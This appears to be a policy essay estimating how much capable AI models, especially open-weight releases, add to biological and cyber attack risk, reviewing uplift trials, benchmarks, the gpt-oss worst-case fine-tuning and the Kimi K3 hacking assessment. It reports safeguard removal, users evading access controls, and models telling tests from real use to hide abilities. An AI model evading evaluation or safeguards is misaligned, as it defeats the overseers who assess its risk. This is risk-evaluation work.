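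None of this refutes Bostrom, who asks what people would do with an easy means of mass killing, which nobody has ever had. Simple chemical weapons are a fairer test than biological ones because they may require much less education than the other kinds. Tin and colleagues, who make this point, found 434 chemical events, three and a half times the number of biological ones, so attempts do seem to rise as the weapon gets easier. But that is still only one event for every 15 million people over three decades, and 26 of the events used butyric acid, which mainly smells foul. On this evidence, one in a million looks at least ten times too high for any weapon that takes real effort.

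The database leaves out purely criminal attacks with no ideological motive, so it would miss many of the disturbed loners who worry Amodei most.

### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gives a reason to expect more attackers than the record suggests. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, which he thinks rarely occur in the same person and may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner might carry out a school shooting but can't build a nuclear weapon. Amodei fears that a capable enough model would give the loner a virologist's ability, so that lack of skill would no longer protect against people with the motive.

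His exceptions show how the protection works. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Aum killed 14 people in the subway. Such cases become huge stories, Amodei says, precisely because they are so unusual. (He calls Seiichi Endo, a member with training in virology, the cult's leader, but that was Asahara.)

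Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against Amodei's claim. He answers that anyone who succeeds at an attack requiring high ability will have high ability, however rarely it occurs together with the motive. This is a sound point about selection, but it makes his claim hard to test because any educated attacker then fits it. Failed attempts are a better test because they require no talent. The 42 incidents, only one of them deadly, suggest that people with some motive and very little ability already exist. Most of these people were probably not trying to kill thousands, so the incidents only partly support his claim.

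Aum fits the claim less well, because a group can bring motive and ability together by recruiting. Asahara didn't need to be a virologist when he could attract someone trained as one. So the separation Amodei describes protects people much better from loners than from organisations, and a model would increase the danger from loners most. A loner also has no accomplices who might talk to the police.

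Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who have the means for mass killing won't necessarily use them. A biological attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen victim. It could also take months of work, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that. A model can supply the knowledge they need, but it can't keep them motivated for that long.

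Amodei thinks the need for months of patience is a flimsy protection, since motives change and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He is right about the hijackers, but they belonged to an organisation, so the objection that attackers lack patience still mostly holds for the untrained loner at the centre of his argument. It would weaken if AI agents took over much of the planning and cut the months to weeks. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but he claims the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

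### Persuasion against access

One might try to reduce the number of would-be killers. Bostrom thinks this would achieve little against an unknown future weapon. He estimates that halving their number would lower the risk by 5% or 10%, and a short formula gives the same figure.

Let *K* be the number of successful attackers needed to devastate civilization, and *R* the number there are. Devastation follows if *K* is no larger than *R*. Nobody knows *K* for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as equally likely: *K* is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If the plausible range covers *m* orders of magnitude, and *R* lies within it, the chance of devastation is

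log₁₀(*R*) / *m*

Halving *R* always lowers its base-10 logarithm by about 0.3, so the chance falls by about 0.3/*m*. That is 10 percentage points when *m* is three and 5 when *m* is six.

His example makes the effect smaller still. He imagines a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, and supposes that the true figure is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. By his definition, devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths. If the victims don't overlap, that takes 1,200 attackers in the first case and 120, 12, two and one in the others. With either 8,000 or 4,000 attackers, civilization is devastated in all five cases. With eight, it is devastated only in the last two, so cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to eight lowers the risk from certainty to about 40%.

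Limiting a model to eight million users would put it out of reach of 999 in every 1,000 people. That might reduce the number of would-be mass killers who can use it a thousandfold, which no campaign of persuasion could do. This estimate assumes that would-be killers are as likely as anyone else to get access. Careful vetting should reduce their number further, while a service that anyone can join with a stolen credit card would reduce it less.

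Persuading people not to attack reduces risk much more when a model only helps them through difficult work, because most attackers would still fail and the risk is then roughly proportional to their number. Even then, cutting access to the model a thousandfold would leave about 1/500 as much risk as halving the number of attackers.

### A number that moves

These calculations treat the residual as fixed, but Ćirković compares it to the richest 1%, whose membership changes every year, and warns that repression enlarges it. He also thinks deradicalisation could shrink it, and that winning back even some people would gain time. Those embittered by a cruel regime may be easier to win back, he argues, because their opposition to it suggests they still have a moral sense.

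The record supports Ćirković only weakly. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom account for 188 of the 565 events in Tin and colleagues' database, and Aum arose in a democracy. However, Tin and colleagues warn that the database may favour countries with established news media, so it is most likely to miss attacks under repressive governments. Even in the novel that Ćirković takes his example from, the heroine's chief ally is an American billionaire who has turned against humanity through radical ecology. Repression is probably one of several sources.

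Imitation could change the number of people who attempt mass killing faster than politics does. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the following two decades, with no change in technology to explain the switch. Killers seem to copy whatever method is in fashion. Biological attacks have not yet become fashionable, which helps explain why there have been so few, but one successful attack might change that quickly.

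### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The estimates below give the number of serious attempts at mass killing with a biological weapon, worldwide, in the ten years after a capable model's release. They assume that the model makes such an attack roughly as easy to attempt as a chemical one is today. The last column shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds if each has a 1% chance of success.

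| Estimate | Attempts in ten years | Where the number comes from | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | Two known efforts in 31 years | 0.6% |
| Middle | 14 | A tenth of the rate of chemical events | 13% |
| High | 400 | One person in a million, then two filters | 98% |

The low estimate takes the two efforts on Bleek's list, Aum and the anthrax letters, and assumes that the future will resemble the past. It would be right if attempts are limited by motive and patience, so that better advice would lead almost nobody else to try. The failed forecasts of earlier decades support this estimate, but Asahara is evidence against it, because difficulty did put him off.

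The middle estimate starts from the 434 chemical events, or 140 in ten years, on the reasoning that they show how often people act when they can get a weapon by ordinary means. Many of those people wanted to frighten or injure a few people. The estimate assumes that one in ten would try to kill on a large scale. This is a guess, and readers who prefer one in thirty or one in three can adjust the answer accordingly.

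The high estimate accepts Bostrom's figure of one in a million, which gives 8,000 people. It assumes that half of them could get a working copy of the model and that one in ten of those has the money, space and patience to use it, which leaves 400. Both fractions, like Bostrom's figure, are guesses. The estimate would be the right order of magnitude if Amodei is right that many people are willing to attempt mass killing but lack the ability. Nothing in the record shows that so many such people exist, but the record could hardly show it, since it covers a period when they lacked the ability to act.

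The middle estimate seems the most sensible for planning before any attack has succeeded. The low estimate assumes that difficulty has never stopped anyone from trying, and the high one depends on a fraction that nobody has measured. If the model helps only people who already have laboratory training, the middle estimate should be lowered towards the low one. After a successful attack it should be raised, because others would imitate the attack.

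## Measure how much the model would help them

The estimates above use a 1% chance of success for each attacker. With the middle estimate of 14 attempts, a model that doubled that chance to 2% would raise the chance of at least one success from about 13% to about 25%. A model that can recite a virology textbook but leaves each attacker's chance at 1% does not increase the danger from these people.

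The release decision therefore needs a measure of uplift. Testing what a model knows is much easier, but a lack of knowledge may not be what stops attackers.

### The weakest stage of a long project

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to plan it, get materials, do the laboratory work and execute the attack, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an untrained attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each of three stages and a 2% chance at the fourth. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 1%. A model that made the three easier stages certain would only double this, to 2%. A model that only raised the chance at the hardest stage from 2% to 20% would bring the overall chance to about 10%.

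The hard stage is usually thought to be hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. People pick it up by practising and watching others, and can't easily write it down. If that view is right, a chatbot that gives excellent written advice leaves most novices about as harmless as before. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They work at SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

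### Questions that virologists find hard

The best-known test of knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio researchers and others published in 2025. It asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones, so guessing rarely works.

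Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the original study, outscored 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialties. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and later OpenAI models also beat the experts. By August 2026 SecureBio was testing a pre-release model that outscored every expert in the comparison on the questions without images.

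This is less decisive than it sounds, because the questions use an expert's vocabulary and already describe the problem clearly. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or notice when an answer is wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the test as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that companies could once help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on tests. Now that models do better than experts, the tests can no longer help rule out danger, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous either. METR wants trials with people to provide the missing evidence.

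### Novices at a computer

The simplest such trial gives novices the questions and lets only some of them use a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI models or with only the internet.

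Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

The study has ordinary weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the public questions online. A more basic limit is that the study included no lab work. If hands-on work is the stage where attackers are most likely to fail, the study carefully measured the model's help with a different stage.

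### Plans written with and without a model

Developers have mostly tested something closer to misuse. Participants write a plan for producing a biological agent, some with a model and some without, and experts grade the plans. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 in 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in a similar trial that year. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic found enough uplift in its own trials to help justify stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

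The measured effect has since grown. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model.) The average score was 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

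If a single error would ruin the project, cutting the number of critical errors in a plan from 6.6 to 4.3 hardly changes the chance of success, while an equal cut from 2.3 to zero could change it greatly. Scores on written plans might therefore improve for years with no effect on the danger and then suddenly matter. They are better as a warning about future models than as an estimate of uplift.

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its usefulness in a biological attack, because they can run it against a practice network and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can rehearse a biological attack from beginning to end, so every measure of how much a model would help with one relies on substitute tasks. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale.

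### Novices in a laboratory

The closest stand-in so far is a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published the results in February 2026. (An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants.)

Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the example. They got safety training and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions,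 and they had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The companies' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

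The models did help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. More of its members also got started. A model that gets more people past the discouraging beginning could raise the number of serious attempts even if it improved nobody's chance of finishing.

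Five people in the trial with no real training also completed the core tasks without AI in about 156 hours, using websites and videos. But Active Site gave them help that an attacker would lack by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate, simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a participant could set up a laboratory or run a whole project alone.

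### What "no significant difference" allows

Only nine people finished the trial, so it is too small to establish that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory, although many people took the result to mean that.

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so people with models finished about four-fifths as often as people without them. So few people finished that a couple of lucky or unlucky participants would have changed this ratio a lot. The confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The table applies that range to the 6.6% of novices who finished without a model, and then to the 14 attackers with a 1% chance each.

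| Effect of the model | Novices who would finish the core tasks | Chance that at least one of 14 attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.24, the bottom of the interval | 1.6% | 3% |
| Ratio of 0.79, the observed result | 5.2% | 11% |
| Ratio of 1, no effect | 6.6% | 13% |
| Ratio of 2.62, the top of the interval | 17% | 31% |

The last column is only an illustration, since the core tasks aren't an attack. But it shows that the same trial is consistent with a model that cuts the risk to a quarter and with one that more than doubles it, a difference that matters when deciding on a release.

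The trial was less precise than planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than its designers expected. They had chosen the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. The estimated effect on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. (The top of this range matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This is probably the best single estimate of uplift for novices with the AI models of mid-2025. Modest help is more likely than none, and a large effect is unlikely.

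The trial does show that the models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, because most of the 77 would then have finished. Both this trial and the computer study used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but the plausible range for the effect began at 2.63 in the computer study and ended at 2.62 in the laboratory. The two studies measured different things, so the fact that the ranges nearly touch means little in itself, but a fourfold gain on questions clearly didn't become a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

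### Bad hands or bad advice

For a release decision, the size of the uplift in 2025 matters less than why it wasn't larger. Better models may not change much if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but they will if novices failed because the models misled them.

Hong and colleagues found evidence for both. Each group rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory technique by watching it. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. But even people without AI did much better than expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. And the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA.

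In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to see how often that bad advice had mattered. The joint SecureBio and RAND analysis focuses on which of the supplied pieces people used in the DNA task, a decision they could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but many of these had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of them also used a method that could have worked.

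Twelve people finished the task. The success rate for the hands-on part would be 21% out of 56 people, but it is 41% out of 29. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure. Still, much of the apparent clumsiness came from wrong choices made before the hands-on work began.

They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They checked the models' advice but didn't run another laboratory trial, so this is untested, though it follows fairly directly from the notebooks. The skill barrier is real but smaller than the headline result suggested, and newer models have already removed some of the other obstacles.

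The trial was soon out of date in any case. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 only from August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. When Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November 2026, the models most participants had used were more than a year old, and a trial with their successors had not yet been run.

### Trained people and the newest models

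The published laboratory trials used novices, but a model may be more helpful to people who already have laboratory skills. They know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, and hands-on work is no longer their main weakness. They are also harder to study. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that there is no obvious way to score success at new research, whereas the steps of an established procedure are easy to check.

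Developers have instead turned to expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous or difficult work out of a model and other specialists judge the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of Anthropic's November 2026 exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams had 16 hours to work on a harmless stand-in problem, involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the time without Mythos 5.2.

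Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic says the model is very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but it overrates how new its ideas are and cites papers only loosely related to the problem. So the work isn't yet good enough, though graders and participants estimate that the model saves experts a great deal of time. There was no comparison group to check that estimate against. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these reports in detail, agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's higher biology threshold. But he doubts this method would catch a sudden jump in advance, and he wants to know what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

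Developers' own assessments are fairly consistent. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones, because its failures limit how far it can replace scarce experts. In its update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that it rated the August 2026 version "High" for biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

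A little evidence comes from actual use. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern do serious dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, not that its models were about to enable an attack. The users appear to have been trained. A company can find such cases only if it hosts the model, and it would notice a patient expert more easily than a novice asking vague questions, so the absence of novices proves little.

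### Biological design tools

Everything so far concerns chatbots. Biological design tools mostly help people who already have the skill to use their output, so they need separate evidence.

The clearest result comes from a 2025 study by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory. They used a model trained on genetic data to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Bettelheim and Owens describe the study as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature.

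About one in nineteen of the bacteriophage designs worked, and finding out which ones took a skilled laboratory. Bacteriophages are among the simplest and best-studied viruses, so the result provides little direct evidence about viruses that infect people. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, takes the result as a sign of what may come, and thinks there is still time to build defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become a proven capability.

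A novice might still get an AI agent to run a design tool. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, using seven leading models, both open-weight and closed. Many agents scored around 80% when asked which tool suits a given function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could run two real tools, one that predicts how viral proteins escape immunity and one that redesigns proteins, but most couldn't do so reliably, often because they mishandled data.

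Giving the agents more biological information didn't reliably improve the results, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what would help. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make these tools usable by non-experts and that this possibility deserves harder tests. The agents mostly lack skill with software, the kind of skill AI models have been improving at quickly. Even with better agents, a novice would have only a sequence and would still need to make the virus.

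Design tools therefore probably empower far fewer people than a good laboratory tutor would, but that doesn't make them safe to release. Suppose trained biologists make 1.4 of the 14 attempts. A chatbot that raises everybody's chance from 1% to 2% adds 0.14 expected successes. A design tool that helps only the biologists, and raises their chance from 1% to 11%, adds the same 0.14. The biologists' successes might also kill more people, because a better design can make the agent itself more harmful. Tests of a design tool should therefore measure how much it helps skilled users, since trials with novices would show almost no effect even if the tool were dangerous.

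According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments.

### How a measurement misleads

Many errors in this evidence make a model look safer than it is. One is that testers may not try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment is often the easiest way to explain what went wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task, so telling people to use them more would probably not have helped. METR suggests that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. With an open-weight model, they can keep doing this indefinitely. Developers can reduce the problem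 by testing properly themselves. OpenAI, for instance, runs its capability tests at the model's highest reasoning effort to get an upper bound.

Tests with safeguards on are misleading for an open release because they measure refusals along with ability. Closed models often declined the RAND questions that touched on dangerous viruses, and in the computer study Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusals on one set of tasks as zero. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or that it refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much safeguards can hide. The two are versions of one model, but safeguards stop Fable from doing certain biological tasks. If Anthropic published the weights, Mythos's ability would be the one that mattered. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the worst case by trying to make the model as dangerous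 as it could.

Safeguards also affect test results less than one might hope. Nearly nine in ten participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The choice of task can mislead in both directions. Questions about laboratory work exaggerate how much a model helps a novice, since answering them involves no hands-on work. The Active Site trial left out buying materials and setting up a workspace, so it may have made the whole project look more achievable than it is. If a model is especially good at those missing stages, the trial would also miss some of its uplift. If a task is so easy that almost everybody succeeds without the model, there is no room to show that the model helps. The core tasks had the opposite problem, since almost nobody succeeded with or without the model. A useful trial needs a task that perhaps a third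 of people can do unaided, and researchers can't identify one without trying it first.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This may distort test results and let a dangerous ability go unnoticed before release.

Results also go out of date, and this is the hardest error to fix. A developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, but a careful trial takes months. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quick tests given to each new model correctly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. People who can run such a trial are harder to find than the money, and this one took a team of four more than a year.

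METR's proposal explicitly assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds that a closed model helps more than anyone thought, so a somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable. METR says this reasoning doesn't hold for a release that nobody can roll back. A developer who plans to publish weights would have to run the trial first, on the finished model with its safeguards removed, and then leave a safety margin for whatever people later learn to do with it.

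## Work out what this release adds to what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already allow. Trials that compare a model with the internet alone overstate this risk if attackers can already get similar help from other models or tools.

### Three baselines

Measuring what a release adds requires choosing a baseline, which is what attackers would use without it. They might have only the web, a closed model, or an open-weight model that another developer has already published. Suppose the new model would give each of the 14 attackers in the middle estimate a 2% chance of success, so that the chance of at least one success is about 25%. The table shows how much of this risk comes from the release under each baseline. The chances in the second column are illustrative.

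| What attackers could use without the release | Each attacker's chance | Chance of at least one success | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web only | 1% | 13% | 12 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 1.5% | 19% | 6 points |
| An earlier open-weight model | 1.9% | 24% | 1 point |

The choice of baseline changes the answer twelvefold. The right baseline is the best help these attackers could get. The web alone is no longer the right baseline for a chatbot, because anyone can download a capable model, but it might still be for a biological design tool that does something no earlier tool could do.

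How much a closed model helps an attacker depends on how often the attacker can get past its safeguards. The 1.5% in the table could therefore be anything from 1%, if the attacker never can and has only the web, to 2%, if the attacker always can and would gain nothing from an equally capable open model.

### The procedure of Kapoor and colleagues

The idea of marginal risk entered the debate over open weights through a policy brief, which urged people to judge open models relative to closed ones or to technologies that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps:

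1. Specify the threat, meaning who would attack and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the release of the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technologies. They also found that people who disagreed had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. The July 2026 dispute fits that description quite well, since the open letter's signatories were thinking of software while Amodei was thinking of biology.

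They found a lack of evidence that open models add risk, but this does not show that the models add none. In 2024, hardly anyone had run the experiments that would show whether they do.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to a real release, that of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the published version, which determined attackers would alter.

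OpenAI simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The assumed attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could improve gpt-oss but could not build a model that good from scratch.

They compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that a skilled jailbreaker could get out of it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

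In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made training data for that skill. On most tests without browsing, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

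No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking. The extra training made little difference, because the model failed mostly from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and OpenAI released it on August 5, 2025. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as "High" in biology, so gpt-oss came out below a level that the company's closed models had just reached.

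The comparison with o3 supports the decision less than it seems to, because people who misuse gpt-oss don't face the host's safeguards that o3 had. The comparison with other open-weight models matters more. Its main error probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. However, they admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and outsiders have since had time to get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

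The scores are also poor evidence of how much a model would help in an actual attack. The fourfold gain that novices got from models on written questions did not carry over to the laboratory, so a lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek's model probably makes very little difference there. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable on this evidence, but it depended on gpt-oss being unremarkable for its time. The same test would have supported withholding a model that was well ahead of every other open one.

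### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American governments have since made a similar comparison for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

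The institutes used two tests to compare Kimi K3 with the leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model that had until then been the open-weight model best at hacking. In ExploitBench, a model has to build attacks that exploit 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

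| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a way through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

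News coverage focused on the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, which matters for the competition between the two countries. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging marginal risk. People who wanted a hacking model they could run privately could get one that scored 24% in June and one that scored 32% at the end of July. So the release added some capability, but far less than publishing a leading American model would have.

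The institutes named no closed model that Kimi K3 matched, but other tests suggest how far it trailed closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. In the same assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April, scored about 41% on ExploitBench, more than Kimi K3 scored later. Kimi K3 was therefore probably three to six months behind the closed models when its weights came out. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests a similar gap. Every model with public results scored zero on one set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now reached the same threshold.

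### The latest estimates of lead time

Lead time is the interval between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a model anyone can download. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) gives the latest estimate for general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, while Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

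Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the lead time as defined here is 64 days. The 93-day figure runs from the same closed model to December 3, so it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lead longer. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

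Lead times for hacking seem to be longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The low estimate comes from brief, separate tasks and the high one from simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Lead times for hacking may be longer partly because Moonshot kept hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the best open-weight model overall isn't the best at hacking.

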